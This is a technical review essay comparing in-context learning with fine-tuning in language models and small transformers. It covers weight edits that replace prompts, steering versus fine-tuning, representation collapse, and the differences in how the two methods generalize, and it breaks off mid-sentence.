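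The proof also applies too widely to show how models learn. It holds for any prompt, even one without examples, for an untrained network, and when another kind of layer replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues describe the effect of successive prompt tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that this form follows from the algebra. Any sequence of changes Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ is gradient descent on some loss, because one can always choose a loss whose gradient gives Gᵢ.

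Their comparison with real training is more informative. In a small transformer trained on in-context linear regression, they computed the weight changes implied by a growing prompt and also fine-tuned the MLP on the same examples. Both sets of changes lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This supports some similarity between prompting and fine-tuning in such networks, but not yet in language models.

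### From one query to a stored rule

To replace the prompt permanently, a developer needs a change that works for every query. In the example, the second query needs its own matrix, D′ = [[0, 2], [0, 2]]. Adding D and D′ gives the right result for both queries. But for a third query with attention output (1, 1), the combined matrix adds (4, 4), whereas the prompt adds (2, 2). No matrix can work for all three queries, since a matrix's output for (1, 1) must be the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

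Adding the fixed vector (2, 2) after the multiplication works for all of them. If a prompt shifts every query by the same amount, one vector captures its effect exactly. This may be why task vectors work so well on simple tasks. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that when the shift varies from query to query, a fixed change can only approximate it. Their exact formula for real transformers, which add each layer's output to the residual stream, includes a vector as well as the matrix.

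Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turned this into a practical method. They run a model on a set of queries with and without an instruction and record the shift δᵢ in each attention output. The best fixed vector is the average shift. For the matrix, they choose the M that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the attention output without the instruction. They apply both changes layer by layer, in small steps.

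Gemma 3 1B added and multiplied lists of numbers with 100% accuracy, both with the instruction and with the changed weights. Replacing the instruction with the changed weights lowered accuracy on French-to-English translation only from 97% to 93%. Accuracy on naming capitals fell from 79% to 48%, although the model had clearly learned many of the answers.

The method could also store invented key-value pairs, which no model could know from pretraining. After the researchers wrote a dictionary of 32 pairs into the weights, the model recalled 91% of them, compared with 100% when the dictionary was in the prompt. Arbitrary pairings, such as foo with complaints, can evidently be moved from a prompt into the weights without ordinary training. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers worded the question differently than they had when computing the weight change.

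### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when steering can replace fine-tuning. If a matrix W receives the input h, changing the weights by ΔW changes the result by ΔW h, and changing the input by Δh changes it by W Δh. Small changes of the two kinds can therefore have the same effect. But steering before the MLP cannot fully reproduce a change to the MLP's output matrix, so the researchers steered the whole residual stream at the end of each layer, after the MLP's output had been added.

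Even there, the two methods have different limits. Write a simplified layer as x + W₂F(x), where F(x) contains the activations just before the MLP's output matrix W₂. Fine-tuning W₂ gives

x + (W₂ + δW) F(x)

and steering with a matrix S gives

(I + S)(x + W₂F(x))

Fine-tuning leaves the first x alone, while steering changes both parts together.

An example with single numbers shows these limits. Let W₂ = 1 and F(x) = max(x, 0), so that the layer doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. Suppose it should triple every number instead. Fine-tuning W₂ can fix the positive numbers but has no effect on the negative ones, because F(x) is zero for them. Steering can triple the negative numbers, but it then multiplies the positive ones by six. Together they can triple every number, because fine-tuning can set W₂ to 0, which removes F(x), and steering can then triple what remains.

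This limit applies to one layer with F fixed. Full fine-tuning can also change F and every other layer, so the example doesn't show that steering can do things full fine-tuning cannot.

In practice, steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average across six benchmarks, including mathematics and commonsense reasoning, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, this kind of steering trains a small network in every layer to compute a different shift for each input. A simpler version, with one trained vector per layer, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short on average, and almost 12 points short for one model on nested list operations. Fixed vectors can thus replace much of fine-tuning, but less of it on tasks that require more computation. When Adila and colleagues trained weights and steering together, both also tended to learn the same directions early on, unless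 the researchers forced them to learn different ones.

### Sixteen examples written into a small model

All these methods fix the form of the change in advance. Skianis and Likas (2026) left the form open in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave a frontier model access to the weights of a much smaller model and asked it to edit them directly, so that the smaller model would perform a task without examples in its prompt.

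The editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. They mainly edited Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters. The six tasks were antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English-to-French translation, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. For each task, an editor received sixteen examples and the exact format of the test, in which "Input:" precedes the query and "Output:" follows on the next line. It could run the small model 50 times and overwrite any weight, but it could not compute gradients. Its instructions did not mention in-context learning or task vectors.

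Skianis and Likas also trained the small model on the same sixteen examples in several ways. One was context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to reproduce its own behavior with the prompt. It minimizes

Σ_y p₀(y | C, x) log [ p₀(y | C, x) / p(y | x) ]

for every answer token. Here p₀ is the original model, which sees the examples C, and p is the model in training, which sees only the query x. Supervised fine-tuning rewards only the correct answer. Context distillation copies the prompted model's whole distribution over answers, including its mistakes, so one would expect it to resemble in-context learning more closely.

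| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as the prompted model | Accuracy with "Q:" and "A:" | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 100% | 89% | 0 |
| Edited by Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 83% | 13% | 8,512 |
| Edited by Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 85% | 31% | 4.4 million |
| Edited by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87% | 16% | 374,080 |
| Edited by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85% | 13% | 545,664 |
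| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 81% | 56% | 494 million |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 81% | 60% | 22 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 83% | 62% | 494 million |
| Trained rank-one change | 88.2% | 83% | 48% | 4.4 million |
| Rank-one change by formula | 12.8% | 12% | 14% | 8.7 million |

Without examples or edits, the small model scored between 0% and 3% on every task. The edited models did about as well as the prompted and fine-tuned ones, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

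These figures overstate the editors' performance because they cover only the runs that an editor finished. With unfinished runs included, Opus 5.5 falls to 80.5% and Gemini to 87.6%. The editors could also draw on prior knowledge of antonyms and capitals, and in about half of the runs examined they added extra pairs of their own. When Skianis and Likas told two of them to use only the sixteen examples, Gemini reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, while the fine-tuned models scored between 86.5 and 88.2%. Given only sixteen inputs without answers and a sentence describing the task, Gemini reached 94% in the 14 of 18 runs it finished. The study is therefore better evidence of what a change of weights can do than of how much can be learned from sixteen examples.

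### A task vector behind a format detector

In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to write a task vector into the weights. It typically measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the last token, then looked for a way to produce the same shift without the examples. The editors often recognized what they were doing, and used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" in 95 runs. Another AI model produced these counts by reading the editors' explanations. No human checked its reading, but the weights support the counts.

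The simplest edits used a few units in an MLP. Each unit has a key k, which determines when it is active, and a value v, which it adds to the residual stream. In the editors' construction, a unit with input h adds

v · g(k·h) / g(1), where g(s) = αs · silu(αs)

α is a constant and silu(z) = zσ(z). When k·h is 1, the unit adds exactly v, the task vector. When k·h is 0, it adds nothing. The editors chose k to match the last token of a prompt in the test format, so the edit had almost no effect on ordinary text.

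Of 87 finished edits to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 32 used this construction. Another 17 changed only the values and reused the model's existing keys. In these two groups, the edit's shift had a median cosine of 0.96 with the measured task vector. The remaining 38 edits changed the vectors for individual tokens or other matrices, and their median was 0.45. In 37 of 47 edits from the first two groups, the visible construction alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy.

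The keys mostly detected the format, not the task. In a typical edit, the main unit's activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. This explains why the edits failed when the prompt was worded differently. With "Q:" and "A:" in the prompt, accuracy fell to 13% for Fable 5.1's edits, though the task vector was still in the model's weights. Even one example in the prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points, because it changed the state that the key was supposed to detect.

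Part of this weakness came from the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the test would use four wordings, its edits became much larger and average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%. On five other wordings, these edits reached only 21%. The fine-tuned models scored 17 to 30%, so they were brittle too. Prompting reached 80%, but the researchers had rewritten all sixteen examples in the new wording, so the prompted model saw new demonstrations of the format.

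### Why the rank-one formula failed

Skianis and Likas also tried the formula from Dherin and colleagues, averaging the changes for the sixteen queries. It reached 59% on capitals but 11% or less on every other task. A change with the same rank-one structure, which they trained by gradient descent in a single matrix, reached 88.2%, so the size of the change does not explain the formula's low scores.

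The worked example suggests one reason. For a new query with attention output a, the averaged matrix adds

(1/16) Σᵢ W δᵢ (aᵢ·a) / |aᵢ|²

so each stored change contributes only as far as the new query resembles the old one. Training can instead choose a direction that works across queries.

Skianis and Likas tested only a simplified version of the formula, though. They changed a single layer and left out the vector that the exact result requires in real transformers. They say their version may understate what the formula can do, and they did not test the more elaborate method of Mazzawi and colleagues. Their result confirms that an exact equivalence for each query doesn't automatically yield a good rule for new ones, but closed-form changes might still work.

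### Similar answers by different routes

The edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 83 to 87% of test items, about as often as the fine-tuned models did (81 to 83%). Most of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. If one model is right 89% of the time and another 88%, both are right on about 78% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. When the prompted model was wrong, the others gave the same wrong answer less than a fifth of the time. Context distillation trains a model to copy those mistakes, yet it raised agreement by only about two percentage points over full fine-tuning.

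The internal states were also similar after the last layer. Skianis and Likas compared how each change of weights shifted the residual stream with how the sixteen examples shifted it. At that point, the cosines between the shifts ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for the fine-tuned models and from 0.67 to 0.87 for the edited ones. But models that are about to produce the same word need similar final states, whatever computation led to the word. Averaged over all the layers that a change affected, the cosines were lower, at 0.51 to 0.71 for the editors and 0.41 to 0.54 for fine-tuning. This comparison is also uneven, because full fine-tuning affects every layer and many edits affect only the later ones.

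Individual cases show more clearly that high accuracy and a close match to the prompt's internal shifts don't always occur together. The researchers wrote a script that inserted a task vector behind a format detector in the same way every time. On average, its shifts matched the prompt's better than those of any editor or fine-tuned model, with a cosine of 0.87, but its accuracy was only 59%. It did well on antonyms, capitals and past tenses but failed almost completely at arithmetic. But in Llama 3.2 1B, Gemini's edits for the two arithmetic tasks reached 100% accuracy, better than prompting, with cosines of about zero.

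The editors sometimes replaced the prompted model's method altogether. For counting the letters in a word, Gemini computed the length of every token in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary, wrote the lengths into the token vectors and used an attention head to add them up. The edited model got every test word right, compared with 86% for prompting. In another case, an editor found a wording that the small model already answered correctly and changed the weights so that the test format had the same effect as that wording.

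The edits varied in the same way when they replaced a general instruction. The researchers used editors with sixteen worked solutions to math problems to make Qwen2.5-1.5B solve such problems from a bare prompt. The edits raised average accuracy from 41% to 59%, the same gain as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. One edit closely reproduced the phrase's effect on the residual stream, with a cosine of 0.95. Another had a cosine of only 0.16 but still reached 57% accuracy.

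For simple tasks such as antonyms, the smallest edits are nevertheless good evidence that prompts and weights can share machinery. Fable 5.1 typically changed 0.002% of the weights, which left nearly all of the original model in place, so the later layers that turn "big" into "small" must be the same ones that the prompt uses. But with a prompt, attention heads assemble the signal for those layers from the examples, while in the edited model a few MLP units supply it whenever they detect the right format.

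It is unclear whether gradient descent arrives at the same arrangement. Skianis and Likas examined the editors' weight changes but did not analyze the fine-tuned models that way. Their trained rank-one change shows that training can find a compact solution when restricted to one. Full fine-tuning changed almost every weight to reach about the same accuracy, and its answers and final states do not show how much of that change was a task vector.

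## The same examples given in the prompt and in training

The most direct comparison gives one model the same examples, once in the prompt and once as training data, and looks for differences that remain when both versions are about equally accurate. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using a rule that pretraining cannot have taught.

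### Two numbers and a nonsense label

Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, such as (37, 80), and the answer was "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs on a square grid, a straight line separates the Baz pairs from the Rud pairs. The researchers varied the angle of this line. At 45 degrees, the label depends on which number is larger. At 0 or 90 degrees, only one number matters, and at other angles the model has to weigh one against the other.

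The main model was Llama 3 8B. The prompted version received up to 200 examples of each label, followed by a new pair. For each number of examples, the researchers also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the same examples in the same order. They then tested both versions on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy rose at a similar rate to similar levels in both, but the fine-tuned version was more confident in its answers.

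The two versions generalized differently, most visibly after only a few examples. If the prompt labeled (37, 80) as Baz, the prompted model tended to give the same label to other pairs that started with 37 or ended with 80. It also tended to draw the boundary near the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger.

These two biases should make some angles easier than others. Reusing the label of a number seen before works well at 0 and 90 degrees, where a single number decides the answer, and comparing the numbers works at 45 degrees. The prompted model was most accurate at these three angles. When the true boundary was at 30 or 60 degrees, the line that best fit the model's answers tilted toward 45 degrees. The fine-tuned model also did better at the three easy angles, but its boundary tilted less toward 45 degrees. Both versions start from the same pretrained weights, so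 it isn't surprising that they share some biases.

The order of the labels could override the rule. When Baz and Rud examples strictly alternated, the prompted model gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, even if the pair's correct label was in the prompt. This happened with all ten sets of examples the researchers tried. More complicated repeating patterns, up to eight labels long, had little or no effect. A model in training usually receives each example as a separate text, so it has no sequence of labels to continue.

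The reuse of familiar numbers looks like the lookup that Gao and Gao traced for foo and bar, in which attention heads find examples that match the query and copy their labels. A shared number such as 37 would be easy to match. But Confavreux and colleagues did not trace attention heads, so this link is a guess.

Both biases also appeared in Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, although several newer or larger models learned the task less well than Llama 3 8B. The biases were weaker when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ranked from "abysmal" to "amazing".

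### Inputs that collapse onto their labels

To compare internal states, Confavreux and colleagues recorded the activation hᵢ at the last token of each query i, in every layer. They then computed the cosine between the states for every pair of queries:

Sᵢⱼ = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

This similarity matrix records how similar the model's internal states are for each pair of inputs. Rotating every state in the same way leaves the matrix unchanged, so it can show that two models share a structure even when their states point in different directions.

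In the early layers, the matrices for the two versions looked alike. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's states had formed two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. Any two pairs labeled Baz had nearly the same state, whatever their numbers were. This is called representation collapse. In the prompted model, the states varied from input to input in every layer. The pairs used as examples in the prompt also had unusually similar states, even when their labels differed.

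The training objective offers a likely explanation for the collapse. Let m be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other one. If we consider only these two labels, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

The answer is correct as soon as m is positive, but the loss keeps falling as m grows, from 0.13 at m = 2 to 0.02 at m = 4, and never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the two groups apart after the model has learned the right answers, which a prompt does not do. This would explain why the fine-tuned model is more confident and why the collapse seemed to increase after accuracy had leveled off.

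Confavreux and colleagues checked whether the collapse depended on how they trained the model. The collapse was weaker with LoRA, but the similarity matrix still looked much more like the one from ordinary fine-tuning than the one from the prompted model. The collapse also occurred when they froze the unembedding matrix, which converts the final state into logits, so it does not require any change to the output layer. Qwen3 8B gave the same results as Llama, with a collapse after fine-tuning, a weaker one with LoRA and none in the prompted model.

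All these measurements come from the last token, though. There, the fine-tuned model has to represent only which of two labels to produce, and it may still represent the numbers at earlier positions. If the prompted model works by lookup, heads at the last token must compare the new pair with the examples, so details of the pair must be available there. The two methods may therefore differ in what each requires at the last token, and not in how much information about the input the whole network retains.

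The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence linking the states to the biases is only correlational. One could test the link by restoring the missing detail to the fine-tuned model's states and checking whether its answers on new pairs change.

### What earlier studies found in layers and heads

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a similar contrast on ordinary exam questions. It compared models given five examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned with LoRA to about the same accuracy, using about 9,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. In each layer, the researchers looked for clusters among the states at the last token. They measured how well these clusters matched either the subjects or the answer letters, on a scale from 0 (no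 match beyond chance) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Model | Subjects, early layers, prompted | Answers, late layers, prompted | Answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without examples, the match with subjects in early layers never exceeded 0.27, and fine-tuning changed these layers little. Fine-tuning mainly affected the second half of the network, where the states came to cluster by answer. This clustering resembles the collapse in the number task but was far less complete.

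The clustering by subject may be partly an artifact. MMLU provides five examples per subject, so if the examples matched the subject of the question, as is usual for this test, all the chemistry prompts contained the same five chemistry questions. Their early states could be similar just because the prompts shared most of their text. The late layers are more informative, since the order of the answer letters is unrelated to the subject. The largest model is an exception in those layers, because its prompted and fine-tuned versions clustered by answer to almost the same degree.

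Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, compared components instead of states. They used problems with a hidden shortcut, such as

(2 + 3) + (−1 − 4 + 5) × (10 + 6 + 2 − 8)

The middle bracket is zero, so the answer is 5 and there is no need to work out the last bracket. To find the attention heads that mattered in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, researchers disrupted parts of its activations and measured the effect on the output.

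Five of the six most important heads in the original model were still among the top six after fine-tuning. With 32 examples in the prompt, only one of the six stayed there. Yin and colleagues call this change a circuit shift. With a control prompt whose examples had no shortcut, four of the six heads stayed at the top, so the presence of examples alone does not seem to explain the whole shift.

They argue that prompting works better on such tasks because it changes the circuit more. The evidence for this is weak. In GPT-Neo, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning on the arithmetic problems (56% compared with 47%), but in Qwen1.5 1.8B, fine-tuning reached 90% on the same kind of problem and prompting only 63%. The amount of data also differed, since the fine-tuned models trained on 1,600 examples. Davidson and colleagues found that even two kinds of prompt for the same task can rely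 on mostly different heads, so we may learn little about training in particular from the small overlap here.

Fine-tuning nearly doubled GPT-Neo's accuracy, from 24% to 47%, but most of the top-ranked heads were the same before and after. This agrees with evidence from models whose internals have been analyzed in detail, where fine-tuning often builds on existing circuits.

### Facts that a model can use only from its prompt

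The two routes also differ in what a model can infer from the same facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then tested whether it could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words ensured that the facts were not in the pretraining data. For the prompted version, they put the entire training set in the context.

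The gap was largest on an existing set of statements about fictional celebrities. Each test item gave a description and asked the model to choose among four names. For the tested celebrities, the training data always put the name before the description. The prompted model was almost always right, while the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model consistently chose names that had come after a description elsewhere in the training data. Fine-tuning therefore failed to teach the reversed fact and also taught the model to prefer those other names.

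A plausible explanation is that attention can search a prompt in either direction. If the question mentions glon, attention heads can find the sentence about glon and retrieve the other word. Training on the same sentence only rewards the model for predicting each word from the words before it, so the model might store a link from femp to glon but not the reverse. Lampinen and colleagues measured only behavior, so they did not test this explanation.

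The gap was smaller for the nonsense comparisons and for facts that belonged to a larger system. In one dataset, the researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones. After training on 2,200 short articles about this world, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. Prompting still did better, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the articles. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact stated about them in the training data.

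Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its context and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting with the original data, and often better. The weights could evidently store these conclusions, so the earlier failures happened because ordinary training had not derived them.

Learning a statistical pattern gave a different result. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* used artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols. One rule, for instance, replaces a symbol with 31 or 123 with equal probability. Because the researchers made up the grammars, they could rule out contamination, where test material appears in a model's pretraining data. They taught the languages to 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

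The researchers checked whether the prompted and fine-tuned versions of each model assigned a lower loss to valid strings than to strings with a single error. Comparing the two versions' losses directly would be misleading, because a model can assign a lower loss to all strings without having learned the grammar. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. When both versions had the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually did better, although prompting came close in a few models.

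On languages with altered grammar rules, prompting and training did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. The advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for prompting therefore does not hold in general. In their tests, a sentence or two in the prompt usually contained everything needed for the answer. No single string reveals a grammar, so the model has to combine evidence from many strings, and gradient descent seems to be better at that.

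The study also compared which test strings each version predicted poorly. The two versions' losses were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This suggests that the two methods start with similar predictions from pretraining and then learn the language in different ways. Part of the decline could be statistical, however. Once a model has learned a grammar in which all the alternatives are equally likely, its losses on valid strings vary less, so noise affects the correlation more.

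### How much depends on the training settings

The results of fine-tuning depend on choices that have no counterpart in prompting, such as how many times the model goes through the data. Yin and colleagues used one pass. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* criticizes this as too few, and instead allowed up to 50 passes and picked the best number. The median best number of passes was 7.5 for the Llama 2 models and 37 for the Llama 3 models, so stopping after one could make fine-tuning look much worse than it is. A fine-tuned model that has barely learned the task will also have changed little inside, which might be why the top heads in GPT-Neo stayed the same.

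Too much training can exaggerate a difference in the other direction, since the collapse in the number task increased with further training. Confavreux and colleagues varied several training settings but say they did not fully explore how these affect the biases and internal states. They did not systematically test early stopping or penalties on large weights, either of which might reduce the collapse. They can rule out overtraining as the only cause, because the collapse developed along with accuracy.

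Model size is another confound. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, criticized earlier work for comparing models of different sizes. The newer studies avoid this problem, but most of their models are small. The evidence for collapse comes from two models with 8 billion parameters. Doimo and colleagues found that the late-layer difference between the prompted and fine-tuned versions nearly disappeared at 70 billion. That model was also more accurate, with 78.5% after fine-tuning compared with 65% for Llama 3 8B, so we can't tell whether size or accuracy brought the two versions closer. Either way, results from 8-billion-parameter models may overstate the difference in today's much larger ones.

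### Similar final states with different geometry

The collapse seems to conflict with the experiments on antonyms, capitals and other word mappings, where Skianis and Likas found that prompting and fine-tuning shift a model's final states in similar directions. One possible reason for the difference is that the model already knew those rules, so both methods could converge on the state that selects the existing skill. A boundary at 30 degrees between Baz and Rud would be new to the model, so each method would have to produce its own solution.

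Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) provide evidence in *IA2* that this explanation is incomplete. They compared prompting and fine-tuning on tasks that language models can largely do already, such as judging sentiment and sorting news articles. They used the same examples for both, trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models to convergence, and compared the outputs of the attention layers token by token. The outputs were more similar in the first and last layers but differed considerably in the middle. So knowing the task in advance does not guarantee similar states throughout the network. Skianis and Likas also found less similarity when they averaged over the layers, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

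Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs before fine-tuning them as usual. With four examples of sentiment classification, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 65% with ordinary fine-tuning to 90%, compared with 85% for prompting. The weights can therefore produce states much closer to those of the prompted model, and this improves accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce such states by itself. Some of the difference in states between the prompted and ordinarily fine-tuned models may arise because the fine-tuned model was much less accurate with so few examples. The number task avoids this problem because both versions were about equally accurate.

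Another possible reason for the conflict is the choice of measure. Skianis and Likas averaged the shift over all test items before computing a cosine, while Confavreux and colleagues compared the states of individual inputs with one another. An average can hide a collapse completely. Suppose a state has three numbers, which represent the task, some detail of the input and the label:

| Input | No examples | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
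|---|---|---|---|
| Baz, pair 1 | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 0, 5) |
| Baz, pair 2 | (0, −3, 1) | (1, −3, 1) | (1, 0, 5) |
| Rud, pair 3 | (0, 3, −1) | (1, 3, −1) | (1, 0, −5) |
| Rud, pair 4 | (0, −3, −1) | (1, −3, −1) | (1, 0, −5) |

Both methods produce the same average shift, (1, 0, 0), so the first measure gives a cosine of 1. But the cosine between the two Baz inputs is −0.64 in the prompted model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, where the detail is gone. With equal numbers of Baz and Rud inputs, changes along the label direction cancel out in the average, however large they are.

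The tasks also differ in how many answers they have. The number task has only two, so a model can discard almost everything about an input and still answer correctly. In the antonym task, nearly every input has its own answer, and a model that merged the states for "big" and "ancient" could not get both right. Fine-tuning might therefore remove just as much irrelevant detail in both tasks but produce a recognizable collapse only when there are few answers. The length of training could also matter. When Skianis and Likas fine-tuned all the weights, they trained for at most 80 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of items.

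Equal average shifts are arithmetically compatible with a collapse, but that doesn't show that one happened in the word-mapping models. The effects of prior knowledge and of the number of answers are conjectures, because the two experiments also differed in model, amount of data and training settings. The number task could separate these two effects, because it has the same two answers at both 45 and 30 degrees. At 45 degrees, the model can already compare the two numbers and only has to learn the labels, while at 30 degrees it also has to learn the boundary. If prior knowledge makes the two methods more alike, their similarity matrices should be closer at 45 degrees than at 30.

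## Prompt learning and stored knowledge in small models trained from scratch

Pretrained models complicate comparisons of prompting and training because they may already have been trained on thousands of similar tasks. It is also difficult to repeat their pretraining with one property of the text changed. Researchers can do this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. Their studies contrast in-context learning with in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored in the weights.

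### One label in two places

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task that much of this work uses. It is based on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each sequence contains eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the model has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character also appears three times among the first eight, so the model can instead find a matching image and copy its label.

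Both strategies give the right answer on bursty sequences, so accuracy in training can't tell them apart. Two tests can:

- For in-context learning, the prompt shows two characters the model has never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Stored associations are useless here, and guessing between the two labels gives 50%.
- For in-weights learning, the ninth character comes from the training set but does not appear among the first eight. The model must remember its label, and guessing gives about 1 in 1,600.

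The researchers trained transformers with 12 layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. In-context learning improved with more bursty sequences, more characters, and more variation among the drawings of each character, while in-weights learning got worse. Most models ended up with one ability or the other. But when some characters were much more common than others, with the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r, the model memorized the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern.

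### Similarity from the prompt, rules from the weights

The two strategies can also generalize differently. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used inputs with two features, of which only the first determined the label:

| Input | First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | A | X | 0 |
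| AW | A | W | 0 |
| BW | B | W | 1 |
| BX | B | X | not shown |

A model that has learned the rule will label BX as 1, because B means 1. A model that goes by overall similarity has no basis for favoring either label, since BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

Small transformers that learned the first three combinations in training always labeled BX as 1. When the combinations were in the prompt instead, the models chose 0 and 1 equally often. The prompt also contained a third label, so the models were not just guessing among the labels in it. Training on sequences that required the rule removed this similarity bias, and the models then applied the rule to examples in a prompt too.

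This resembles what Confavreux and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, where the prompted model tended to reuse the label of any example that shared a number with the new pair.

### Prompt learning that fades

The early Omniglot experiments ended after about 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. This is surprising because all the training sequences were bursty, so the model could still solve all of them by copying from the context. Adding layers did not prevent the fading, and using more characters only slowed it. The fading also occurred when they replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA models.

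They suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the network. Widening the residual stream slowed the fading. On data that only one strategy could solve, a wider stream consistently helped memorization but not in-context learning, so the extra width probably worked by reducing competition. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading. It also helped when applied only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. That fits other evidence that MLPs store much of what a model memorizes.

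Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization wins its competition with copying because softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching images, so copying always leaves a small loss that memorization can remove.

The models' accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly, although they should have done well on it if memorization had replaced copying.

### Two strategies that share a layer

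In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a likely explanation in a smaller model. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, and it learned 12,800 characters, some of which were rotated or mirrored versions of others. Each sequence contained only two labeled images before the query.

Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with 25, and the query is X. Three tests show where the answer comes from:

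| Context | Answer from the context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| X → 25, Y → 24 | 25 | 24 |
| Z → 24, W → 31 | none | 24 |
| Z → 40, W → 31 | none | 24 |

Early in training, the model answered 25 in the swapped-label case, and by the end it answered 24. It also chose 24 when that label followed the wrong image, and its accuracy on such sequences was 98.7%. But when 24 was missing from the context, it did barely better than chance. The fully trained model therefore used its memory only to choose among the labels in the context. The in-weights test in the 2023 study left the right label out of the context, which would explain the low scores.

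The switch from one strategy to the other happened almost entirely in the first layer. While the model learned from context, it used an ordinary induction circuit, in which layer 1 copied information about each image to the label after it and layer 2 looked up the matching label.

Later in training, the layer 1 heads attended to the label instead of the image before it. The researchers believe that these heads then used associations stored in the weights to turn each label into a typical image of its character, so layer 2 could keep comparing the query with whatever it found at each label. They could not confirm this conversion directly, but two tests suggested that the change happened in layer 1. When they gave earlier versions of the model the final layer 2, the versions behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they fixed layer 1 at one point in training, behavior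 hardly changed after that point.

In-context learning developed more slowly without memorization, so the two strategies do not only compete. When the researchers made memorization useless by reassigning the labels in every sequence, the model made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it a finished layer 2 from the standard training run.

That layer might have been useful because of the earlier period of in-context learning. To test this, the researchers trained another model on data that only the memory-based strategy could solve and took layer 2 from different points in its training. The layer enabled in-context learning when they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, switching the model to the standard data no longer produced in-context learning.

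Singh and colleagues captured this mixture of help and competition in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of the lists they used, and a target value of 1 for each, its loss is

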